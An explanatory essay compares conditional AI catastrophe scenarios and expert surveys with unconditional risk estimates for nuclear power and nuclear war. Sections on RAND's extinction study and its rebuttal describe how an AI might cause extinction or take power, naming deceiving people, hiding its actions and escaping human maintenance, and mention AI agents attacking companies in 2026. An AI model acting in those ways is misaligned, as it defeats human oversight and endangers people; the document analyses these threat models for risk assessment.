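# Comparing conditional AI catastrophe scenarios with unconditional risk estimates for other technologies

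## What separates a conditional risk estimate from an unconditional one?

A *conditional estimate* gives the probability or severity of an outcome on the assumption that some earlier event or state has come about. Many estimates of AI risk are conditional. For example, an analyst may assume that a capable system has escaped human control and estimate how likely a catastrophe would then be. An *unconditional estimate* gives the probability of an outcome in a stated period, taking into account the chance of every earlier step. Specialists in nuclear power, nuclear war or laboratory accidents more often make this kind of estimate, such as the chance of a disaster within a year or a century.

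Anyone who ranks dangers has to deal with both conditional and unconditional estimates. In 2022 the US Congress required a federal assessment of catastrophic risk from AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues carried it out at the research organisation RAND (*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024). They put the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, but gave no number for AI and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain", a term for cases in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes.

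### Risk as engineers define it

A common engineering definition of risk goes back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Each set of answers forms a triplet of scenario (s), probability (p) and damage (x), and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

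R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" criticizes the shorthand "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. A better measure is a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of damage at least that great. The paper also adds a final entry to the list of scenarios for those nobody has thought of yet, so that analysts have to defend a probability for them instead of leaving them out.

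Risk in this sense differs from *hazard*, the source of possible harm from which a scenario starts. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it on a liner is a small one because the liner is a safeguard. They add in a footnote that removing the probabilities from the triplets leaves pairs of scenario and damage, which describe only the hazard. Much writing on AI catastrophe likewise describes a detailed scenario and a terrible outcome without giving a likelihood. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) judged that most work on catastrophic AI risk was still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios.

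A *pathway* is one causal route from a hazard to a harm, and a *scenario* is a description of a pathway and the circumstances it assumes. A single hazard can have many pathways. For example, a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory may die out after three infections or spread by aeroplane. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises most public attempts to estimate AI risk for measuring what a model can do and stopping before they trace any pathway. It treats a capability as a source of risk and a test score as only an input to the estimate. The analyst still has to ask who would use the capability, against what target and by which route.

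### The arithmetic that connects the two

Write C for the catastrophe and H for the hazard. P(C|H), read "the probability of C given H", is the conditional estimate. The law of total probability connects it to the unconditional one:

P(C) = P(C|H) × P(H) + P(C|not H) × P(not H)

Suppose catastrophe has a 20% chance if the hazard arises, the hazard has a 5% chance of arising in the next 25 years, and catastrophe has no other route. Then

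P(C) = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.01,

or 1% over the 25 years. In this example the period comes in with P(H).

P(C|H) is only one of the three independent numbers the formula needs, and the other two can change the result greatly. If the hazard had a 50% chance of arising, the same 20% conditional estimate would yield an unconditional risk of 10%. If the hazard had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the result would be 0.02%. If catastrophe also had a 2% chance of occurring in a world without the hazard, that would add 1.9 percentage points to the original 1%, and most of the risk would lie outside the scenario the analyst had studied.

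### Four claims that sound alike

Let X be an AI model that can coach people through difficult laboratory work on viruses. Four different claims about X tend to turn up in the same discussion, sometimes in the same paragraph:

- A catastrophe is possible given X. Some pathway exists, and the speaker has said nothing about how likely it is.
- A catastrophe has probability p given X.
- A catastrophe has probability p overall, with the chance that X never comes about already counted in.
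- X adds a certain amount to a risk that existed before it.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an expert survey from July 2025, is a useful example for telling the two apart. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk, meaning the risk without the AI capabilities in question, at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% on the assumption that large language models reach several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

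The probability given X is 1.5%, of which X adds 1.2 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked about the year 2028, so an overall probability would also require the chance that models have those capabilities by then. If that chance were 50%, the overall probability would be 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 0.9%. This sum is only an illustration, because median answers to separate questions need not combine this way. A journalist who wrote that experts see a 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic caused by AI would wrongly omit the condition and attribute the 0.3% baseline risk to AI.

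### What an estimate can be conditional on

In these examples, the condition was an event or capability that must come before the harm can happen. A condition can also describe the state of the world throughout the scenario.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel first assumed "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific safeguards, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. When the panel assumed pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. Only the assumed world differs between the two counts. An unconditional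 estimate would also require the probability of each of those worlds and of the many worlds between them.

The panel's definition of catastrophe also needs careful interpretation because it covered either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind.

Estimates presented as unconditional usually rest on assumptions too. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They generally interpreted each claim as resting on the assumption that people would keep reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspected that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they acknowledged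 that economic growth can also make global systems more fragile. An unconditional estimate therefore accounts for every step in the causal chain, but it still depends on assumptions.

The least visible condition is that the analysis itself is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered an expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. What the expert has really calculated is the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The law of total probability applies again, with "the argument is sound" in the place of H. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it does:

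P(C) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is a thousand times the expert's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is at the low end of the range Ord and colleagues cite. A statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals implied a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and journals never retract many of the flawed papers they print. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could just as well hide an overestimate as an underestimate, but when the estimate is almost zero, nearly any alternative is higher.

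Including the chance of the hazard lowered the 20% estimate in the worked example, whereas allowing for a mistake in the model tends to raise a very low calculated risk, such as one in a billion. A writer who skips both steps when comparing AI with a technology in that range exaggerates the gap by overstating the AI risk and understating the other.

### Frequency, belief and ignorance

An engineer and an AI forecaster may both write "1%" and mean different things by it. Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. They used "probability" for a degree of belief, which measures a state of knowledge, and they used frequency to set its scale. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have that a blind draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce number 632 or lower. Someone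 who gives a horse that probability of winning tomorrow is as confident in the horse as in the draw, even though nobody can run tomorrow's race a thousand times.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recommended frequencies for events that repeat and degrees of belief for a single venture, such as a mission to Mars. For events that repeat at an unknown rate, he recommended a curve showing how confident the analyst is in each possible rate. Supereruptions fit this last case, since geologists have identified 47 of them in an incomplete record. A first loss of control over an advanced AI system looks much more like the mission to Mars, so its probability would be a degree of belief.

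A person's degree of belief can change when they learn something, even if the world has not changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters who saw the results of a randomised trial of how far language models help people with laboratory work mostly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, though only slightly. The trial gave them new information but did not make an outbreak any harder to cause.

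Risk analysts also distinguish randomness (*aleatory* uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). Willis and colleagues instead use "aleatory" for what is knowable in principle and "epistemic" for what is not, but the standard senses apply here. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die. An observer has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the share of starred faces could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

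Lohn objects that a single probability of AI catastrophe blurs together how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much remains unknown. Two experts can both estimate 25% even if one has firm evidence about every possible outcome and the other has almost none. Lohn would have experts state the three separately.

Kaplan and Garrick would have rejected the remedy. When data are short, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", and Kaplan saw no defect in the traditional theory that newer theories of evidence needed to repair. But in practice the disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Their curve widens as evidence gets scarcer, so it would also distinguish between Lohn's two experts. On either view, a decision-maker who is given a 25% estimate also needs to know how much evidence supports it.

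### 20% beside 1 in 100,000

In an invented example, one source estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe if humans lose control of an AI system, and another estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disastrous release from an industrial plant. The first number is 20,000 times the second, but it would be careless to conclude that AI is 20,000 times as dangerous as the plant.

Dividing one figure by the other gives a meaningless number. The 20% takes the hazard as given, while the plant's figure includes the chance of the initial fault and of every safeguard failing after it. Engineers work out that chance with event trees (diagrams that run forward from the fault) and fault trees (diagrams that run backward from the failure). The plant's figure is also a rate, since engineers generally express probabilities per unit of time, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes, while the 20% is not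 tied to a unit of time. The two figures may also refer to harms of different severity, since Beard and colleagues warn that some of the studies they reviewed do not specify how severe the event would be.

A conditional estimate can make a nuclear plant look dangerous too. An engineer could quote the chance of a disastrous release given that the cooling has failed and the containment has cracked. That chance might well be far above 20%, but it would not be the yearly risk of living next to the plant.

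Even if the harms are equal and losing control is the only route to an AI catastrophe, which risk is greater depends on the annual chance of losing control, which the comparison left out. If that chance were 1 in 20,000, the two risks would be equal, because 0.20 × 1/20,000 = 1/100,000. If it were 1 in 100, the same 20% would make the AI risk 200 times the plant's. If it were 1 in a million, the AI risk would be one-fiftieth of the plant's.

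## What do scenario studies of AI catastrophe estimate?

Few scenario studies of AI catastrophe give a probability like the 20% in that example. Some examine whether a catastrophe is possible, and others describe how one might unfold. The studies that do give a probability differ so much in their assumptions, the harm they count and the period they cover that two estimates of 10% can describe very different risks.

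### Could an AI kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which one convincing scenario would disprove. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all.

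The team made generous assumptions about the AI. They asked only whether it could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. For the nuclear route, they even assumed it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. But they also set a strict standard for the outcome. The collapse of civilisation would not count, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

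RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the world has too few warheads to irradiate all its usable farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100%. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that its authors could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route and could not rule it out. One obstacle was that the power stations and data centres an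 AI needs would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. The authors called geoengineering with the industrial gases a "true extinction threat" that might falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

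They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard, but not completely impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. He added that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The report also considered combinations of scenarios. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

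### Why "very hard" is not a probability

The RAND team did not try to estimate a probability. One workable scenario would refute their hypothesis whether its chance was one in ten or one in a trillion, and finding none would not have shown that the probability was zero, since they could have missed one. Vermeer writes that the team doubted the value of existing forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. RAND's 2024 assessment of six hazards also gave no number for AI.

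The chance of an AI causing extinction would depend not only on how hard that is to do, but also on how many systems tried, what resources they had and how soon anyone noticed. Climbing Everest is very hard, but hundreds of people reach the summit in a typical year because many well-equipped climbers try. RAND's scenarios describe outcomes without giving their likelihoods, so Kaplan and Garrick would call them a description of the hazard.

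However, if an AI that lacks any of the four requirements must fail, the chance of extinction by these routes can't be higher than the chance that an AI meeting all four will exist. Someone who put the chance of such an AI this century at 10% would have to put the chance of extinction by these routes at 10% or less. RAND doesn't estimate the chance of such an AI, though Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create one, perhaps unintentionally.

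### Does losing control leave unlimited time?

The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. It mainly argues that an AI could take power without killing many people. The Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

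The argument reveals a gap in RAND's analysis, because many of the obstacles RAND found depend on people still being able to resist. For example, an AI making greenhouse gases in secret would have to evade international monitoring, but not if it already controlled every government. An AI with that much control could spend a century building robots to run its power stations before it harmed anyone. With enough time, it could meet RAND's requirements for physical control and independence from human maintainers, and it would have much less need to deceive people.

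But more time would not give the AI a reason to kill everyone. The Observatory writes that extinction could follow "if desired". An AI might also destroy humanity as a side effect, for instance by taking the land and energy people need to live, but that is a separate argument and is not part of the reply.

The reply also depends on the loss of control being permanent. Its example fits this poorly, because the German occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, when the armies of other countries defeated Germany. An AI that ruled the whole world might have no such rivals, but then the surrender of one small country to a much larger army is little evidence of how easily an AI could gain so much power.

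Physical obstacles would hinder an AI more before a takeover than after it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the machine-learning professor Eric Xing says an attempt to assemble a virus would probably fail, because one misplaced piece ruins the virus. An AI in secure control could keep trying, but one that still had to avoid detection might get only a few attempts.

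The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects to predictions of extinction in general, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. RAND's hypothesis is easier to falsify than the Observatory's reply, because one good counterexample would disprove it.

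RAND's finding therefore applies to an attack on people who can still fight back, and it doesn't cover what would happen after a permanent loss of control. The reply gives reasons to think the probability of extinction after such a loss could be high, but neither RAND nor the Observatory estimates how likely the loss is.

### Stories and crisis exercises

A narrative forecast describes one course of events in detail, usually with dates. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster. In one ending, the company races a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the developers slow down and regain control of their systems. *AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending.

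A detailed story also has a lower probability than a summary of it. Suppose a story contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening as told. The chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The disaster at the end could be more likely than that, because it could also happen in ways the story leaves out. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* contrasts the sudden "rogue AI" event in *AI 2027* with a gradual loss of human power. Evidence against the sudden event would be only weak evidence against the gradual loss.

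In early 2026 the authors graded their story's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, two years of developments in the story would take about three years (24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months). The grading is useful evidence about timing, but it has little bearing on whether an AI that improves this quickly would turn on people, which is the difference between the two endings.

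Crisis exercises start later, when something has already gone wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants had to decide how to respond to an imagined "robot insurgency". Participants recommended faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan drawn up before any crisis. That advice could be sound even if the emergency were very unlikely, so the exercises are not forecasts.

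Other work looks for conditions that many scenarios share. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish four pathways: an AI that pursues the wrong goals, people who use AI to do harm, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy systems too soon. The severity of each depends on factors such as how much outside access the AI has and whether society can still recover. An analyst could try to measure some of these factors, but the framework lists causes and conditions without estimating how likely they are.

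### Calculating doom from the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They identify four main ways humanity might survive, which they call survival stories. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment*, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity.

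Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each probability in the calculation assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%. The first two factors give a 25% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, and the last two give a 25% chance that it destroys humanity if it does. Their product is an unconditional estimate, as in the worked example with the hazard H. Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument from 2022 also multiplies conditional probabilities, but its steps are events that lead towards disaster rather than safeguards against it.

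Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of numbers. The four middle columns give the chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
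| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because the disagreement compounds over four steps. The paper mistakenly applies that factor to survival, where the two chances, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. For someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, the paper puts the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

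Cappelen and colleagues do not claim to know which row is right, but they argue that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must have more than a 75% chance of working, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can be so sure. They expect powerful AI systems to compete with people for resources, and they point out that oversight depends on fallible people and shutdown switches.

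That argument depends on the probability assigned to each safeguard and on how many safeguards the analyst lists. A reader who is 96% confident in the plateaus gets a risk below 5% even if every later safeguard fails. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working after the others failed would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that an analyst could add other survival stories, but they see no obvious reason why these would vindicate the strong optimist.

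The period matters even more for a comparison with other technologies, because the paper covers "a few thousand years" into the future. Sceptics argue that today's methods may not lead to human-level AI and that developers may run out of human-written training data. The authors reply that such limits may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. They say their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but a reader could fully accept their 5% figure and still put the risk for this century much lower.

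Their definition of "doom" is also broader than RAND's "extinction." It includes a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

### What the surveys ask

Survey respondents decide for themselves how to weigh the pathways to catastrophe. The organisation AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues.

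For one question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median answer for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%, conditional on such machines existing.

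Journalists more often quote a different question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about how likely it is that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question does not specify how far AI will advance, so one respondent might assume very powerful AI while another allows for the chance that it never arrives. The survey would then average a conditional estimate with an unconditional one.

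AI Impacts ran the newest edition of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. The median had doubled in about a year, while the mean had barely changed. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, and they answered long before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside companies.

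Small changes in a question's wording can change survey estimates considerably. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general, even though the general question covers loss of control and every other cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

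*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where the audience was asked to estimate the risk on the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded". The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap to several causes, including an audience that had chosen to attend, so nobody can tell how much of it is due to the condition. The biorisk forecast described earlier left less room for interpretation because it specified which capabilities respondents should assume.

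News reports can misstate what the experts judged. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. The condition and the period are correct, but the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged each kind of risk separately, so the 10% was not their estimate for AI as a whole.

Some individual forecasts specify both a clear outcome and a period. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He named no condition, so the estimate is unconditional. The article's opening summary changes the period to "this decade", which has only about four years left. Hubinger's figure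 is similar to the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, but the survey question also includes disempowerment and sets no time limit. His answer to that question would therefore have to be at least as high as his ten-year extinction estimate, and could be much higher.

| Study | Condition | Outcome | Period | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's extinction study (2025) | An AI tries to kill everyone | Complete extinction | None | Possibility: very hard, but not ruled out |
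| Existential Risk Observatory's reply | Humans have lost control for good | Extinction | Unlimited | Argument for possibility |
| *AI 2027* | Rapid AI progress and a particular series of decisions | Near-total loss of life in one ending, survival in the other | Mainly 2025 to 2030 | Dated story, no probability |
| Smith and colleagues | An AI emergency has begun | A workable response | The crisis itself | Advice |
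| Sienicki and Sienicki | Advanced AI exists | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | None | List of causes and conditions |
| Cappelen and colleagues | None overall; each step assumes that earlier safeguards failed | Extinction, lasting near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | Rough probability: at least 5% |
| AI Impacts 2023, machine intelligence question | High-level machine intelligence exists | Extremely bad effects, such as extinction | Long run | Conditional probability: median 5% |
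| AI Impacts 2024, extinction question | Unclear ("future AI advances") | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Probability: median 10%, mean 18% |
| Hubinger's forecast | None stated | Extinction | Ten years | One person's unconditional probability: above 10% |

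## Where do the risk figures for other technologies come from?

Analysts get most risk figures for other technologies by multiplying several probabilities, each one after the first conditional on the steps before it. Some of those steps have happened often enough to count, but analysts have had to rely on judgement for others. The figures look firmer than the AI estimates they are compared with because they come in units such as "per reactor-year" and some have decades of experience behind them.

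### Nuclear power: from a worst case to a calculation

The first official American study of a major reactor accident was much like today's AI scenario studies. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, in which its experts described the worst accident they thought credible at a large plant. They assumed the plant had no containment building (the thick shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident) and estimated 3,400 deaths. They estimated the likelihood at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), a 10,000-fold range.

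The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) replaced that guess with a calculation. Nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the team that produced it for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers now call the method *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the accident sequences, give each one a frequency and a consequence, and add them up. Large water-cooled reactors had not run long enough for anyone to count meltdowns, but engineers knew how often pumps, valves and diesel generators failed. The team combined those failure rates using event trees and fault trees.

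An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. Suppose a hypothetical plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. The emergency generators then either start or fail. If they fail, the operators either restore power before the fuel overheats or do not. The tree splits into two branches at each of these points, and each path through it is one accident sequence.

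Analysts estimate the probability at a branch with a *fault tree*, which traces a failure back to its causes. Suppose the plant has two generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A fault in their shared switchgear, with a probability of 0.0006, would also leave the plant without power. The analyst adds the two probabilities and gets 0.001.

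If the operators fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten, this sequence damages the core with a frequency of

0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year, or 1 in 100,000.

A real assessment adds up many such sequences to get the plant's *core damage frequency*. Even then the public may come to no harm, because the containment may hold. Suppose that the invented plant has only this one sequence, and that its containment fails in one core-damage accident out of ten. The frequency of a large release of radioactive material is then

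1/100,000 × 0.1 = 1/1,000,000 per reactor-year,

which happens to be the goal that the NRC sets for reactor designs (a limit, not an estimate of any plant's risk).

The 0.1 in that sum is a conditional estimate, and nuclear specialists sometimes publish such figures separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites a 1982 calculation of casualties and costs whose title includes "Conditional on an 'SST1' Release". SST1 is the most severe category of accident.

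The chain can also extend from a release of radiation to a death. EPRI, the research institute of the American power industry, considers a plant with a large early release once in 100,000 years. For one real plant, the chance that such a release would cause an individual's early death was 1.5 in a million. Multiplying the two gives that person a yearly risk of about one in 67 billion. A speaker can therefore make nuclear power sound dangerous or safe by choosing which of these correct figures to quote.

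### What happened to the 1975 estimate

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Their summary for the public, which compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, drew heavy criticism. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the event trees and fault trees but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

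That accident gave some support to both the critics and Rasmussen's team. The team had warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than the giant pipe breaks that regulators worried about at the time, and the accident began with a small loss of coolant and got worse through operator error.

Analysts have since found things the team missed. NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, lists failures that were less familiar in 1975, including leaking pump seals, dependencies between systems and single causes that disable several components at once. But experience had also revealed new ways to rescue a plant during an accident, so some corrections raised the estimated risk and others lowered it.

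### The calculations against the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving aside a few early and experimental reactors that melted some of their fuel, five have had a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The expected number over the same period would be one at Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000, and 0.2 at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

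The comparison makes the calculations look a little worse than it should. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the American studies did not cover. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it may be better to count three accidents than five. American water-cooled reactors alone have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. If their true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by now would be about 22%, so a meltdown would not be very surprising. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 5%. The record therefore casts doubt on the lower figures for the fleet so far, but it is weak evidence about plants built or refitted since.

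Containment has a worse record. Of the five meltdowns, only the one at Three Mile Island had a containment building that held almost all the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable containment, and all three damaged reactors at Fukushima leaked. Five cases are far too few to give a failure rate for a modern plant, but anyone who assumes a 0.1 chance of containment failing after a meltdown is relying much more on engineering analysis than on experience.

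Part of the gap between the calculated risks and the accident record may come from what the studies leave out. Rasmussen's team excluded sabotage, and later studies commonly do the same. An attacker deliberately chooses the worst combination of failures, so the breakdown rates of pumps and valves are little help in estimating how often that combination would occur. In NUREG-1150 the NRC estimated core damage from external causes, such as earthquakes, for only two of the five plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that risk assessments considered only damage to the reactor core, even though the used fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious hazard.

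A cause missing from the model can add more risk than all the causes in it. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts off the invented plant's outside supply, disables both generators and prevents repairs. Including that flood would add 1 in 10,000 a year to the core damage frequency, ten times the figure the analyst calculated. A published figure of 1 in a million therefore covers only the causes the analyst listed, which usually exclude attacks on the plant.

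### Nuclear war: counting what has not happened

The simplest way to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war is to count the years in which nuclear weapons were used in war. That happened in one of the 82 years from 1945 to 2026, which gives about 1.2% a year. But only one country had the bomb in 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

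Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war put only a loose upper limit on the risk. By a statistical rule of thumb, when nothing has happened in n years, the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any yearly rate up to about 3/n. Here that is 3/77, or 3.9% a year, which would make a nuclear war within a century 98% likely. The record alone is therefore compatible with both a tiny risk and near certainty over a century.

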